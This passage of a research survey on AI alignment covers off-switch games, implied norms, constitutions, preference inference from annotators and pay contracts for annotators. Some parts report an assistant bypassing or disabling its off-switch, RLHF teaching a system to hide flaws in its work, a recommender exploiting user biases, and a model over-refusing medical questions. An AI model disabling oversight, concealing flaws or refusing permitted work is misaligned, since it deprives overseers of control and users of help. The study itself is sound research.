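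The human may also lack information that the system has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that helps a user delete files. The assistant gets the code from another agent and checks it before anyone runs it. The user knows which version of the operating system she runs, and the assistant knows which version the code fits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

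| | Code fits version 1.0 | Code fits version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code immediately and asks only about the newer code. Acting in the user's interest therefore means bypassing her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

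If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that full communication in either direction always lets one side decide everything without loss. Partial improvements are less reliable. In some of their games, giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or adding a limited channel between them can make the assistant defer less often.

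*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets stricter conditions for shutdown. The system must always rank blocking the switch as worse when the human wants it off, and causing a shutdown as worse when she wants it on. Its preferences about the task must also be independent of its preferences about the switch. A system that met these conditions would not bypass a human because it estimated that her error rate was too high. But a self-driving car that met them would also have to obey a toddler holding the switch, so somebody would need to decide in advance who may hold it.

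Two assumptions of the original game matter most for present systems. The first is that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then choose for itself. The second is that the robot already aims to maximise the human's utility. The game shows why such a robot would accept correction, but not how to build one, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to rules such as maximising expected utility. The game is good evidence that overconfidence is dangerous, but much weaker evidence about what any particular model will do.

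### Implied terms

Ownership, authority and revision determine who will deal with a gap, but an agent often has to deal with one before it can ask anybody. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier research on accidents in AI. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on moving boxes. Later, a vase of water stands in its path, and the robot ignores the vase and knocks it over.

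A human mover whose contract pays by the box and doesn't mention vases would still walk around a vase in her path. She knows that if she broke it, the employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would feel ashamed. Lawyers call unwritten obligations, like the one to avoid the vase, implied terms. Courts enforce some of them, custom enforces others, and conscience works even when nobody is watching. Implied terms also protect the mover, since no court would expect her to finish the job if the employer locked her out.

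Adding a rule about vases would not be enough. If the boxes held urgent equipment for trauma patients, the mover should hurry and let the vase break. But if the vase were sacred and the patients believed breaking it would hinder their recovery, she might have to reconsider. A general instruction to change as little as possible fails in the same cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need norms from outside the reward function, and that AI systems will have to predict which actions a community would condemn in a given setting.

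They distinguish learning norms from learning preferences. An annotator's click shows which of two answers one person prefers, whereas a norm is a lasting pattern in how a group behaves and what it punishes. People may privately dislike a rule and still expect one another to follow it, so a developer could record every individual's preferences correctly and still miss the norm.

Language models have an advantage over the robot, because the text they learn from is full of people praising, blaming and excusing one another. Stanczak and colleagues warn that what models learn about social norms this way is uneven. A model might suggest an evening in a bar to someone who lives where alcohol is forbidden, or treat remote work as unprofessional because it was trained mainly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic. They report that existing models mostly reflect Western values, and that it is still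 unclear how much the datasets of social norms collected by researchers improve alignment.

A model may also know a norm but fail to apply it when nobody mentions it. A good test would use the same instruction to move the boxes and vary only the circumstances, such as whether the boxes held books or medical supplies. A model that protected the vase out of habit would pass half of that test.

### Constitutions that need an interpreter

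Developers also write down some of the missing terms. The principles in Constitutional AI are short and general, such as promoting fairness or avoiding harm. The model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers and to compare answers for training. AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, but these leave many cases to the model's judgement.

Such documents are incomplete contracts too. "Avoid harm" covers many more situations than a list of forbidden answers could, including ones the drafters never imagined, but somebody has to decide what it means in each. Parties to a contract can take disputes over its meaning to an independent court. Under Constitutional AI, much of the interpretation falls to the model that the document is supposed to govern. If the model wrongly interprets "avoid harm" as a reason to refuse every question about medicine doses, it will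 rate refusals higher in the comparisons it produces, and training on those comparisons will reinforce the mistake. Developers can catch such errors only in the cases they inspect.

Stanczak and colleagues also describe debate, which is closer to a court. AI systems argue for competing answers, and a human judge picks the best-supported one. Debate brings back an independent decision-maker, but it uses human time that written principles were meant to save.

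Stanczak and colleagues also caution against taking the contract comparison too literally. Many of the people a model affects had no part in drafting its terms, whereas a contract suggests two clearly defined parties who need only finish their agreement. Different groups will also want different terms, and their views will change. The researchers therefore want affected communities to help decide what models should optimise, and to keep revising those decisions. This would make the terms more legitimate, but they would still have gaps.

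### An agent with no wage, reputation or court

The main objection to this is that an AI system, unlike the mover, has nothing to lose. It earns no wage, it doesn't need a good reference for its next job, and no court can order it to pay damages. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that external penalties seem difficult to carry over to AI.

They reply that people also punish themselves. Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that people can see their own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator", and children show something like this ability early. Very young children protest when someone breaks the arbitrary rules of a game they have only just learned, and by age three they understand that a rule can apply in one setting and not in another. A developer could build a rough equivalent by making the system assign a loss to any action it predicts people would judge wrongful. This requires no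 wage, since rewards in training change a system's behaviour without paying it.

That reply only partly answers the objection. The prediction of disapproval would also come from limited data, so it would have gaps like any other reward. The choice of spectator the system learns to predict matters too. Garber and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lang and others, which found that when people see only part of what a system does, RLHF can teach it to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws. A system that learned to avoid the disapproval of such people could do so by hiding the broken vase. The developer would need judgements from people who knew everything the system had done, and these are the hardest to collect.

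The companies that build AI systems do face pressure from customers, journalists and courts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that Google has to care when its software offends people, because employees, users, investors and advertisers react. The company can then retrain the software, so outside penalties indirectly influence the software's behaviour. This works reasonably well for a public scandal, but badly when the people harmed are not customers or when nobody traces the harm to the software. In every case, the correction comes after the damage.

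## What can honest answers reveal about what a person values?

Even if annotators answer honestly and have no wish to steer the model, their answers depend on their values, their mistakes in judgment, and how they interpret the question. The developer sees only the answers and has to infer the values from them.

### Strong preferences and careful choices

Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest comparisons fix rewards only up to an added constant, and even the unit is less secure than it looks. A more general version of the formula is

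P(y preferred to y') = σ(β(r(y) − r(y'))),

where β measures how closely a person's choices follow her rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call β the rationality constant. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the better answer. The usual formula sets β to 1 for everybody.

Maya is careful but only slightly prefers answer B to answer A. Her gap in favour of B is 0.5, and her β is 2. Tom is careless but strongly prefers B, with a gap of 2 and a β of 0.5. For both, β times the gap is 1, so each picks B about 73% of the time, and the reward model assigns each a gap of 1. If all of Tom's gaps are four times Maya's, the two can't be distinguished by collecting more comparisons.

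This matters when people disagree. Suppose Maya instead prefers A by 0.5, while Tom still prefers B by 2. She picks A 73 times in 100 and he picks B equally often, so their pooled choices are tied. But if their rewards are in the same units, B is worth 1.5 more to them combined.

A developer could try to measure Tom's carelessness separately, with repeated or golden questions. But he may be careless about geography and careful about housing, and widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues note. Unlike a click alone, payments can give Tom a reason to take more care, and asking him to give up money for his preferred answer can show how much it matters to him.

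Honest comparisons do reveal the relative strengths of one person's preferences. If Maya picks B over A 73% of the time and C over B 88% of the time, the gap in value between C and B is twice the gap between B and A, whatever her β is, as long as it is the same for both comparisons. The developer can work this out only because Maya sometimes makes mistakes. An annotator who never did would pick the better answer every time, whether the gap was 0.1 or 10, so the developer would learn her ranking but not how strong her preferences were.

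### Values and mistakes can trade places

For a single person, the missing constant and unit matter little, since neither changes which answer is best for her. A more serious ambiguity is that behaviour does not show which of a person's choices serve her values and which are mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

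One way to model a person is with a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns R into a policy π, a list of what she would do in every situation, so the planner contains all her skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the policy, and any pair (p, R) explains it if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner that turns R into π. Every reward function therefore fits the person's behavior when paired with some planner. To prove this, they choose the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows π completely.

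Suppose an annotator always clicks on B rather than A. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three explanations, which they call degenerate, that fit this choice as well as any other behaviour.

| Explanation | Reward for A | Reward for B | How she chooses | What she would want the model to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher reward | B |
| Anti-rational | 0 | −1 | Takes the lower reward | A |
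| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes B whatever the rewards are | Either |

An anti-rational annotator always picks the answer she likes less. If she likes answer B less than answer A, she picks B, just as a rational annotator who prefers B would. A developer who wrongly assumed she was rational would train the model to write the answers she likes least.

Such an annotator is unlikely, but milder cases are easy to imagine. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice holds a full house and chooses to call rather than fold when Bob bets confidently. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. Similarly, an annotator who always picks the longer of two answers may value detail, or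 may value accuracy and mistake length for thoroughness.

Most of us would be confident we knew what Alice wanted if we watched her play when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only because we already assume a great deal about how people pursue what they want.

Asking the annotator what she values does not get around the theorem either, because her answer is also behaviour. "I prefer B" is evidence about her values only if her statements follow her values, which is an assumption about her planner. Full honesty therefore rules out the anti-rational annotator who says the opposite of what she wants, but not the one who sincerely reports that the longer answer is better.

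Companies meet this problem when they choose whether to rely on what people say or what they do. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes how Netflix first relied on the ratings viewers gave to DVDs, then on how much people watched and whether they stayed. Ratings can mislead because people often don't state what they really want, while inferring preferences from actions assumes that people act rationally. The paper cites an experiment on web links that found "negative engagement", where people clicked because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system that maximised clicks would have frustrated them more.

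### Why the simplest explanation is no safer

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and an observer might hope to choose among pairs (p, R) in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Running the planner on the reward generates the policy, so no pair that explains a policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate explanations each consist of the policy plus a line or two of code, which makes them among the simplest available. And if some pair (p, R) describes a person sensibly, the pair (−p, −R), which reverses both her values and her way of pursuing them, is only two minus signs longer, so a preference for simplicity can't separate her values from their opposite.

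Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much, since the indifferent explanation runs as fast as the policy does.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a search for the simplest explanation would miss it. One of their examples is anchoring. In a 2004 experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To separate values from error, an explanation has to specify how large this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some reverse their own verdict after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim about complexity with examples but do not prove it.

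The proved part also has a condition, because program length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. The result covers languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers, take little code. That includes the languages people use, so the condition does not weaken the result much.

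A system that knows nothing about R can't rule out a large loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the system does, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. With two options and rewards between −1 and 1, the worst loss is 2, which occurs if the system picks an option worth −1 over one worth 1. Tossing a coin halves this to 1 on average, and no other rule guarantees a smaller average loss.

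### What an assumption about error can restore

Developers know more than that. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that enough data and a few modest assumptions about people's rewards and planners will make inference possible again.

The Bradley–Terry model already contains such an assumption, because the developer requires β to be positive. If B wins 73 comparisons in 100, β times the gap is about 1. A β of 1 with a gap of 1 fits, and so does a β of −1 with a gap of −1, which describes the anti-rational annotator. Requiring a positive β rules her out, but no set of clicks could justify doing so, because she would produce the same clicks as a rational annotator with the opposite values.

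But people don't err only at random. Suppose B is better than A by 1, but A is longer, and its length makes it seem better by 1.5. Annotators will pick A about 62% of the time, and the reward model will rank A ahead by 0.5. If a developer knows that length misleads people but underestimates its effect as 1.2, subtracting 1.2 from A's score will still correctly rank B ahead, by 0.7.

The developer could estimate the effect by padding some answers with empty sentences and counting how many more comparisons they win. But somebody still has to judge that the padding is worthless. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what people value or what counts as rational that can't be learned from observation alone.

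Chan and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Each simulated person moved through an artificial world with ten states and two actions, pursuing one of 64 possible reward functions. An observer watched up to 30 steps and calculated how likely each reward function was. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by the probability it gave to the true one.

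An observer that assumed a systematically biased person erred at random could end up worse off than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias in her, but not its exact strength, still did better than one that assumed random error.

An observer who knew the bias exactly learned more from seven of the eight kinds of bias, each at its most favourable strength, than from perfectly rational behaviour. Chan and colleagues explain this with an example about driving. A rational driver joins a lane and stays in it whether or not she likes speed, so her driving doesn't reveal whether she does. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so the observer can tell which she prefers. Maya's occasional mistakes were useful for the same reason.

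These results are encouraging, but they come from simulations in which the true reward was one of 64 candidates and the observer was told which bias to expect. Many other strengths of bias made inference worse. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because a real person's true reward function is unknown, so an estimate can't be checked against it. The simulations therefore show how valuable the right assumption about error would be, but not how to find it.

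Gorman and Armstrong doubt that anyone could write a full list of such assumptions by hand. Some seem too obvious to state, such as that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Others, such as a rule that moral values outrank tastes, settle conflicts within a person.

Gorman and Armstrong also warn that a system that learns people's biases can exploit them. In their simulation, a recommender picked one of 1,000 videos each day and tried to get the user to finish it. Users differed in what they enjoyed and in how easily tricks such as cliff-hangers held them. A recommender that knew both got users to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off, with an average score of about −2.4, where doing something else scored zero. One that always offered the most enjoyable video scored about +3, though users finished only about 46% of its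 choices. They conclude that AI systems should learn values directly rather than by way of biases. Their result depends on the recommender aiming for finished videos. Correcting a reward model for length is less risky, although a model could learn about the bias from the same data.

### When there may be no preference to find

All of these methods assume that the person has a reward function, even if it is well hidden. Ghafouri and colleagues question this assumption and rank annotators' responses by how much they reveal about values. A non-attitude has no opinion behind it and reveals nothing. A constructed preference, formed on the spot, reveals something about what the person weighs. A genuine preference reveals the most, even if the person has not fully settled it. The researchers separate these from measurement artifacts, which are responses where the task itself failed, for example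 because the annotator misunderstood the scale.

Opinion researchers have long made this distinction. In 1964, Converse found that on several political issues, people asked the same question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Comparing two answers from a model is often easier than judging a policy, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many annotators have stable views when one answer is clearly better. They expect more trouble with questions about harm, neutrality or emotional support.

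One response can't show which kind it is. The developer has to ask again and change something:

- Showing the same item in a later session tests whether the view lasts. Random-looking changes suggest a non-attitude.
- Rewording an item without changing its meaning tests for constructed preferences.
- Swapping the order of two answers exposes people who favour whichever comes first.
- Comparing answers to different items about the same value shows whether the person has a coherent position.

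A person who consistently takes "helpful" to mean comforting will pass all four. To find her, the developer has to interview annotators or compare how different groups use the word.

Repeating items adds little to the cost of annotation. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that, at $0.50 per annotation, 500 repeats would add $250 to the $5,000 cost of 10,000 annotations. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator.

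That number may be too small for paired comparisons. An annotator who prefers B and picks it 73% of the time will give the same answer twice with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. An annotator who tosses a coin will do so 50% of the time. With 20 repeats, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 11 percentage points, so the developer often can't tell a modest preference from none. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. The test works better for large swings on a 100-point scale.

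### How inconsistent are real annotators?

The two datasets suit different tests because PRISM includes repeated answers, while PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated prompts for harm, includes very similar prompts.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues compared 683 pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted the 136 pairs (about 20%) whose scores differed by at least 15 points as inconsistent. This overstates the problem, because nearly all of the 136 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the annotator may have liked one answer better. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of the similar prompts she rated. They matched prompts but not answers for this figure, so it probably overstates the problem too.

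The PluriHarms comparison used seven pairs of prompts and 673 pairs of scores. By the same 15-point rule, 240 of the score pairs (36%) were inconsistent. However, the researchers judged one prompt to be worse than the other in four of the seven prompt pairs. In 106 cases, the annotator had noticed a real difference and scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher.

Under a stricter count, 78 cases (11.6%) are troubling. In 47 of them, the scores differed by more than 30 points although the prompts asked for the same thing in different words. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. In the remaining 31, the annotator scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

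Adding annotators helps when individual swings in scoring cancel out, but it doesn't remove a shift in the average. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software drew large swings from 22% of annotators, but the swings cancelled, and the prompts averaged 48.2 and 49.3. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7. More annotators would only make the 15-point gap more certain, and a reward model trained on the scores could learn that one phrasing of a dangerous request is less harmful than another.

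Even this evidence is open to doubt, because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a request to "maximize reactor power output" may sound more innocent than one that mentions ignoring alarms. Three equivalent pairs are also too few to show how common the effect is across subjects.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm. They used "inconsistent" in a different sense, which does not involve repeated or reworded questions.

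They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided how widely her scores varied within a theme by how widely they varied across random sets of the same number of prompts. A low ratio means she scores prompts in the same theme similarly. They treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

That reading can penalise people for distinguishing between prompts on the same theme. Suppose Priya and Leo each score six prompts about animal cruelty and six about fraud, with three severe and three mild prompts in each theme. Priya gives every cruelty prompt 90 and every fraud prompt 10, so her ratio is 0. Leo gives the severe prompts 90 and the mild ones 10 in both themes, so his ratio is about 1. Yet Leo has paid more attention to the content of each prompt, and he might give exactly the same scores a month later.

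The same difference could explain why annotators with higher ratios also gave lower scores on average (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable judges are more permissive. But a stable annotator who excuses the mild prompts in an alarming theme will also have a higher ratio and a lower average.

The average scores of the two halves of the annotators differ by over 13 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that removing the less consistent half moves the average score by that much, but if the halves supplied equal numbers of scores, removing it would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

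The reversals come from simulated votes by five annotators at a time, with scores above 50 counting as harmful. Compared with votes drawn from all annotators, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The paper does not derive the 18.6% from these counts. Some prompts near the threshold would probably flip after any change of voters, so dropping annotators at random and recounting the reversals would be a useful control.

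### Other explanations for changing scores

A person's scores may change because she is careless or because she learns during the task. After seeing several bad answers, she may rate a plain greeting higher than she did at the start. PRISM annotators rated answers within conversations, so a score could reflect what came before. Some people may also have changed their minds, but we cannot distinguish them from people who had no opinion by repeating a question.

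Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether some types of people are more inconsistent than others, but age, education, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. The ratio varied more between themes than between annotators, which is evidence against a few bad annotators being the cause. The variation between themes could mean that people have firmer views on some subjects than on others, or that some themes contain a wider mixture of mild and severe prompts.

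Their evidence shows fairly clearly that wording changes some honest scores by large amounts, but it is much weaker on whether the annotators they would remove have worse judgement than the ones they would keep. A developer could test this by repeating identical prompts and asking people who contradict themselves to look at both scores and explain the difference.

### What an accurate answer would be

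Checking an annotator's accuracy also requires deciding what she should be accurate about. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts, including what a community believes. Or they can represent the public, with their own authority to decide how a system should behave.

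| Role | What makes an answer right | Coyne's example | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers would have given it | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The designers' own labels, or agreement among annotators |
| Evidence about facts | It is true | Is this medicine dose correct? | Agreement among annotators with relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about a community | The community holds that view | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Whether the annotators represent the community or know its views |
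| Authority | The annotators have fairly decided it | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | Whether the selection and the vote were fair |

Suppose an annotator thinks it is acceptable for a model to quote an offensive lyric, and the designers disagree. If her job is to extend their judgement, she is wrong and they can overrule her. If her job is to provide evidence, her answer gives them a reason to reconsider. If she belongs to a panel with authority, the panel's decision binds them even if they remain unconvinced.

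What counts as an honest answer also depends on the annotator's role. An annotator who is asked to apply the designers' judgement answers honestly when she picks what she thinks they would choose, even if she dislikes it. If she were on a representative panel, the same answer would misreport her view. A preference formed while answering is a problem mainly for a developer who wants evidence of existing opinions. Jurors often form a view only after they hear the case, and this is not considered a flaw in the verdict.

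Published projects have taken different positions. The OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". When choosing annotators, they counted it against a candidate if fewer than 75% of the candidate's labels agreed with their own. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this approach as evidence. A 2022 method called jury learning comes closer to authority. It models each annotator and requires the developer to choose which groups decide, and in what proportions.

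Many projects mix the roles without saying so. InstructGPT's annotators had instructions to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but an annotator could take that as a question about company policy, her own opinion or public standards. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators disagree so often. If so, some of the inconsistency that looks like a lack of preferences arises because annotators weren't told which question to answer.

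Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each quality, with the role matched to that quality. This would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts when the qualities conflict. Coyne concedes this but replies that any method that produces a single reward already makes that decision implicitly.

The claim that annotators have authority is the hardest to justify. Coyne argues that they could have it only if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by their judgments. Workers whom a company hires for convenience and dismisses for disagreeing meet neither condition.

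The choice of role also determines what paying for accuracy would achieve. A bonus for matching the designers' labels suits annotators whose job is to apply the designers' judgement to new cases. The same bonus would give members of a representative panel a reason to guess what the designers think, even though the developer recruited them to decide for themselves.

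## How can annotators be paid for effort that nobody sees?

An annotator who applies the designers' judgement or votes on a panel has to read the answers first, but the company can't see whether she does. It also can't base her pay on the finished model, because that reflects many people's labels mixed with AI-generated data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites several preference datasets in which more than 20% of the labels were noisy. It proposes checking a sample of each annotator's work and tying her pay to the result.

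### Care as a hidden choice

In one model, the annotator chooses a level of care θ between 0 and 1. On a fraction θ of the comparisons, she reads both answers and picks one as a careful person would, and on the rest she tosses a coin. If careful people pick answer B with probability p, she picks it with probability ½ + θ(p − ½).

The company sees only a sample of n checked answers, and her pay w depends on how that sample turns out. The two sides' utilities are:

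- annotator: u(w) − c(θ)
- company: V(θ) − w

Here u(w) is what the money is worth to her and c(θ) is what the care costs her, which rises faster as she approaches perfection. V(θ) is what the labels are worth to the company, with diminishing returns. Any contract has to satisfy two constraints:

- Participation: E[u(w)] − c(θ) ≥ U₀, where U₀ is what she gets by turning the job down.
- Incentive: θ is the level of care that maximises E[u(w)] − c(θ), given how her pay depends on the checks.

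The first-best is what the company could achieve if it could choose θ itself. Only the participation constraint would then apply, and the company would pay a fixed wage that just covered the annotator's effort and outside option. The second-best is what the company can achieve when the annotator chooses θ and both constraints apply. The company's loss from hidden effort is the difference between the two.

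That gap depends on how she feels about risk. Suppose working through a batch of comparisons with care θ costs her the equivalent of $10θ² in effort, she could earn $20 elsewhere, and the company wants θ = 0.8. A checked answer passes with probability (1 + θ)/2. The company checks one answer, pays her $29.60 if it passes, and fines her $2.40 if it fails. Because of the $32 difference, each unit of care raises her average pay by $16. Her marginal cost of care is 20θ, so she chooses θ = 0.8. Her average pay is then $26.40, the same as the company would pay if it could see her care.

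For an annotator who cares only about average pay, one check is enough and hidden effort costs the company nothing. But she pays a fine one time in ten even when she does what the company wants. Most people would want extra money to take that risk, roughly in proportion to the variance of their pay, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. If the company spreads the same $32 over 100 checks, the standard deviation of her pay falls from $9.60 to $0.96. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore assume that annotators dislike risk, and ask how fast the gap closes as the company checks more answers.

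### Checking an annotator against herself

Companies usually check an annotator's answers against an expert's, but this is a weak test when tastes differ. If a careful annotator and an expert each independently choose B 73% of the time, they agree on only 61% of comparisons, while an annotator who flips a coin agrees with the expert on 50%. The agreement rate is (1 + kθ)/2, where θ is the annotator's care, from 0 for coin-flipping to 1 for full care, and k measures how strongly agreement depends on care. In this example, k is only about 0.21.

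Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many expert checks it would take to tell a fully careful annotator from a less careful one in four preference datasets. They assumed the best case, in which the checker knows exactly how often people prefer each answer. On three of the datasets, telling the two apart reasonably reliably took 100 to 500 checks. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, the experts would have to inspect several hundred labels per annotator, and the company could just as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

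Their alternative is to show the annotator some comparisons twice and count how often she agrees with herself. She can then hold any opinion without losing money. Here k = 1 − δ, where δ is the share of comparisons on which she still guesses after reading carefully. In their main pay simulations, δ is 0.02, so a fully careful annotator repeats her answer 99% of the time.

One check gives k²/(1 − k²θ²) units of information about the annotator's care. At θ = 0.8, one repeated question with δ = 0.02 gives about as much information as 54 of the expert checks in the example above.

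But a δ of 0.02 looks optimistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. When their first preference had been slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6%). The sample is small, and participants could also answer "about the same", so the numbers don't carry over exactly to a two-way choice. If we take the 68% at face value and assume that everyone was fully careful, δ would be 0.64, and the company would need about 18 times as many repeats to learn the same amount. Repeats would still beat the expert checks in the example by a factor of about three, and Liu, Wang and colleagues report that their results hold for a wider range of δ.

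Two other problems are harder to fix with more repeats. The agreement rate depends only on the product θ(1 − δ), so a careful annotator who is often torn looks the same as a careless one with firm views. The model also assumes that careless annotators choose at random, but an annotator who always picks the longer answer, without reading either, will agree with herself perfectly and collect full pay.

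### A bonus or a piece rate

Once the company has a score, it has to convert it into pay. Under a bonus contract, it pays a base wage, plus a fixed bonus if enough of the checked answers pass. Under a linear contract, it pays a piece rate for each answer that passes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that, with n checks, the gap between first-best and second-best shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best bonus contract and 1/n under the best linear contract. No contract can improve on the 1/n rate. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 10,000 cuts the gap about 100-fold with linear pay and about 14-fold with a bonus.

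This is surprising, because a pass mark ought to work very well with a lot of data. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the bonus result to more general ways of estimating care and explains what goes wrong. For an annotator who takes exactly the care the company wants, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks at the rate 1/√(n log n). Since she nearly always passes, this variance is almost equal to her chance of failing. The gap in the company's payoff shrinks at the same rate, because the company has to pay a risk-averse annotator for the chance that she will fail despite taking that care.

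An annotator who knows about the test can adjust her care in response, unlike the thing being tested in an ordinary hypothesis test. If her care were fixed above the pass mark, her chance of failing would fall exponentially as the number of checks, n, grew. But when more checks make her safe, she can take a little less care and still almost certainly get the bonus, so her care drifts down toward the pass mark. If the company raises the mark to keep her care constant, the gap between the two also shrinks.

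Suppose each checked answer gets a quality score with a standard deviation of 1, and the annotator earns a bonus if her average score is above a set mark. Suppose also that the bonus is worth as much to her as the effort of raising her average quality by one point, valued at her current marginal cost of effort. With 100 checks, she aims about 0.17 above the mark and fails 4.8% of the time. With 400 checks, she would fail about 0.04% of the time if she kept aiming that far above the mark, but she aims only about 0.10 above it and fails 2.1% of the time.

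By contrast, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) had earlier found that bonuses are optimal and the gap shrinks exponentially. But they assumed that the worker has only a few possible levels of effort, so she can't reduce her effort slightly. Continuous effort seems more realistic for annotation, since anyone can skim one more paragraph.

Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that a bonus still gives the company clearer control, because annotators settle near the pass mark, which the company sets. With linear pay, how much care annotators take at a given rate depends on how burdensome they find it, which the company has to estimate. In favor of linear pay, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, note that exactly optimal contracts can be opaque and brittle, whereas linear ones are robust when the company knows little about its workers.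 *How Humans Help LLMs* compares bonuses with linear pay only through theorems and simulations, so it leaves open how real annotators would respond. Theorists are also studying harder cases, such as the one in *Brave New Data* (2026), where an expert's existing knowledge is hidden as well as her effort.

### Which questions make good golden questions

Golden questions in which the longer answer is clearly worse can catch an annotator who always picks the longer one. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for golden questions from their model.

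The first is high certainty. If careful people split evenly on a question, an annotator's answer can't show whether she read the question. One of their examples of a bad golden question pairs a request for the history of the bed with two long, similar, competent answers.

Second, golden questions should look like ordinary ones. If an annotator can spot them, she can read only those carefully and answer the rest at random, and her score won't reflect the quality of her other work.

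Liu, Cai and colleagues use an existing reward model to find golden questions cheaply. The model estimates the probability p̂ that people would prefer one answer to the other, and the company keeps the comparisons the model is most certain about, which are those with the highest 2·|½ − p̂|. Human experts can then remove the bad ones. The team recommends between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, because annotators can more easily defeat a check that relies on a small set.

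The method was tested on six preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in the tenth of cases where it was most certain. This is reassuring, although the preferences in one dataset, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4 rather than people. And if past annotators consistently overrated answers that sounded confident, a reward model trained on their choices could be very certain about questions it gets wrong. The company would then pay new annotators to repeat the old mistake.

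Annotators can most safely ask a chatbot about questions that are easy for an AI system. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes how paying for accuracy becomes increasingly expensive as AI errors become rare.

### The experiment on Prolific

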